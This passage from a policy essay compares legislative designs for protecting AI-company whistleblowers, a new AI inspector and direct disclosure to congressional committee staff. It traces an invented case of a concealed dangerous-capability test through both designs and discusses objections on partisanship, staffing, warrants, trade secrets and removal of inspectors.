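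The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by barring auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and requiring licensed verifiers to send their findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. But it would not protect an engineer who confided in an auditor or verifier. Grassley's bill and the June draft do ban reprisal, but neither lists outside auditors among the people an employee may tell. An employee might argue that an auditor is someone "working for the employer" with authority to investigate, but relying on that argument would risk their career.

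The remaining design is protected disclosure straight to cleared committee staff, which is close to what the Senate wanted for intelligence officers in 1998. POGO still wants Congress to let those officers approach any committee with jurisdiction. For AI employees, Grassley's bill would provide much of the legal protection. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a paper in support of the bill, explains that employees could share possible trade secrets with oversight bodies without breaching their contracts, but could not publish them. This design is quick, and the president cannot dismiss committee staff, but those staff cannot open a company's logs.

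Of the four options, the new inspector and direct disclosure to a committee look best, because an inspector can reach the evidence and a committee does not depend on the president. Auditors would depend on a company's promise. Extending an existing inspector general's remit would take almost as much legislation as creating a new office, and the inspector general would still have to hire AI specialists.

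### An invented case

Suppose Congress has enacted both designs, with the 1998 Act's time limits for the inspector. An engineer at a very large developer helps run a test in which an unreleased model gives people with no training in chemistry a workable plan for making a nerve agent. The developer releases the model and publishes a safety report stating that no test crossed its danger threshold. The engineer finds in the internal logs that a manager has relabelled the run "invalid". She believes the company has hidden the result from the government. The logs would prove what happened, but the company deletes them after 90 days.

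She copies nothing, but in her complaint she gives the run's number, the system that holds the logs, and the names of two colleagues who saw the result. She leaves out the model's answers because they would be dangerous no matter who received them. The table shows what happens to the complaint under each design, with time counted from the day she files.

| Day | Through the AI inspector | Directly to committee staff |
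|---|---|---|
| 0 | The inspector receives the complaint and tells both committees that it exists and when it is due | Cleared staff from both parties meet the engineer in a secure room |
| 1 | The inspector orders the developer to preserve three months of test logs | The chair writes to the developer asking it to preserve the same logs |
| 3 | The inspector's specialists read the logs at the developer's office | The developer's lawyers offer the committee a briefing |
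| 10 | The specialists watch the developer repeat the test | The developer gives the briefing and shows a summary, but not the logs |
| 14 | The inspector decides whether the complaint appears credible | The chair decides whether to issue a subpoena |
| 21 | The complaint, the finding and the developer's reply reach both committees | The developer must produce the logs, if the chair issued a subpoena with a seven-day deadline |

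An order covering three months of logs doesn't reveal which run interests the inspector, so it gives some protection to the engineer, one of the few people who knew about that run. The committee's letter can be just as broad. Destroying the logs after receiving the letter could be obstruction of Congress, so even a request has some force.

The manager may also have been telling the truth. If the participants had accidentally seen an answer sheet, the run was invalid and the safety report was accurate. The inspector's specialists can check this on day 3 and watch a clean test a week later. If the model again produces a workable plan, the inspector can easily find the complaint credible. If it does not, the inspector can report that too, and the engineer may still take her doubts to the committees. Committee staff who have seen only the company's summary on day 10 cannot tell whether the manager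 was telling the truth.

The inspector's timetable depends on the developer's cooperation. If the company refuses entry on day 3, the inspector has to ask a judge for a warrant, which might take several of the 14 days. Both committees already know the due date, and if the inspector fails to act, the engineer can go to them herself without security direction.

In the other column, Congress hears the substance on the first day, three weeks sooner. But the next step depends on the chair, who may decide not to issue a subpoena, and a company can resist one. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed records from Backpage, an advertising website, and a court did not order its chief executive to comply until the following August.

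Three weeks is too long if the public can already use the model to plan an attack. The FRONTIER Act would require a licensed verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model. The inspector should have the same duty to refer such risks. In this case, the specialists could make the referral soon after reading the logs on day 3.

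The engineer would do best to use both designs. She could file with the inspector, then tell committee staff the same day what she had alleged and where the logs were. The inspector would have access that the committee lacks. If the committee heard nothing from the inspector, it would still know what to ask about.

### Objections

Committees are partisan, and the Ukraine complaint and the complaint about Gabbard divided them largely along party lines. But both complaints concerned the president or an official close to him, and a report about a company does not automatically help either party. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that protecting AI whistleblowers has been less controversial than one might expect, even among industry figures who usually oppose regulation. This could change if a developer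 became closely identified with one party. Delivering every complaint to the senior members of both parties at the same time would help, because a chair could then refuse to investigate but could not keep the complaint from the other side. CRITIC similarly sent each warning to all its recipients at once.

A shortage of technical staff is harder to fix, because AI companies pay far more than Congress or the Commerce Department. An inspector could use outside experts. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order a licensed verifier to check an earlier finding at any time, and verifiers could subcontract specialised work. In the invented case, a verifier could repeat the nerve-agent test under the inspector's supervision, as long as it was not the firm that had approved the developer's safety report. Committee staff need less expertise, because they only have to recognise that a log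 and a public report don't match and ask the company why.

An office that pays attention to everyone may also attract many weak complaints. The intelligence agencies' experience is mildly reassuring, because only a small share of complaints to the ICIG's office use the urgent concern procedure. The share might be higher at AI companies, where many employees worry about their company's products. Beri and Baker recommend giving the office enough staff to sift reports properly, because people stop reporting to an office that does not respond. They also suggest an advice service for employees who are unsure whether they have reasonable grounds, which could prevent some weak complaints.

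Rewards might further increase the number of complaints. Beri and Baker propose paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, perhaps the 10 to 30 per cent that financial regulators offer. In their sample, money was a motive in 27 per cent of cases and moral concern in at least 87 per cent, so a new office could reasonably begin without rewards and add them if too few people came forward. The sample contains only 30 cases, all prominent and successful, so it cannot be used to estimate how many weak complaints an office would receive. It is more informative about the danger to employees, whose employers retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of the cases.

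Companies would object to inspectors on their premises. In 1978, in Marshall v. Barlow's, the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. The Court did not require probable cause to suspect a crime, so a specific complaint from an insider should usually be enough to get one. In 1984, in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, it held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it reveals them after promising confidentiality. A careful law would give developers a chance to object before a judge, leave the logs with them, and punish officials who leak. Members of Congress could still reveal secrets, because the Constitution protects them from lawsuits over what they say in debate, which is another reason to keep the most sensitive material out of the complaint.

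Finally, a president could dismiss the inspector, as Trump has dismissed many inspectors general. The Supreme Court has become less willing to let Congress restrict such removals. Congress could avoid the problem by placing the office in GAO, its own audit agency, whose head serves a 15-year term and does not answer to the president. But in 1986 the Court held that Congress cannot give the head of GAO executive powers, so a GAO inspector could investigate and report, but someone else would have to suspend a dangerous model.

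The FRONTIER Act contains a safeguard that would be easier to adopt, although its sponsors may not have intended it for whistleblowers. State attorneys general, whom the president cannot dismiss, could opt in to receive the incident reports that reach the Under Secretary, including those from the public. If Congress widened the definition of an incident to include hidden test results, the engineer's complaint would reach several offices outside the federal government, and removing the inspector would no longer be enough to suppress it.
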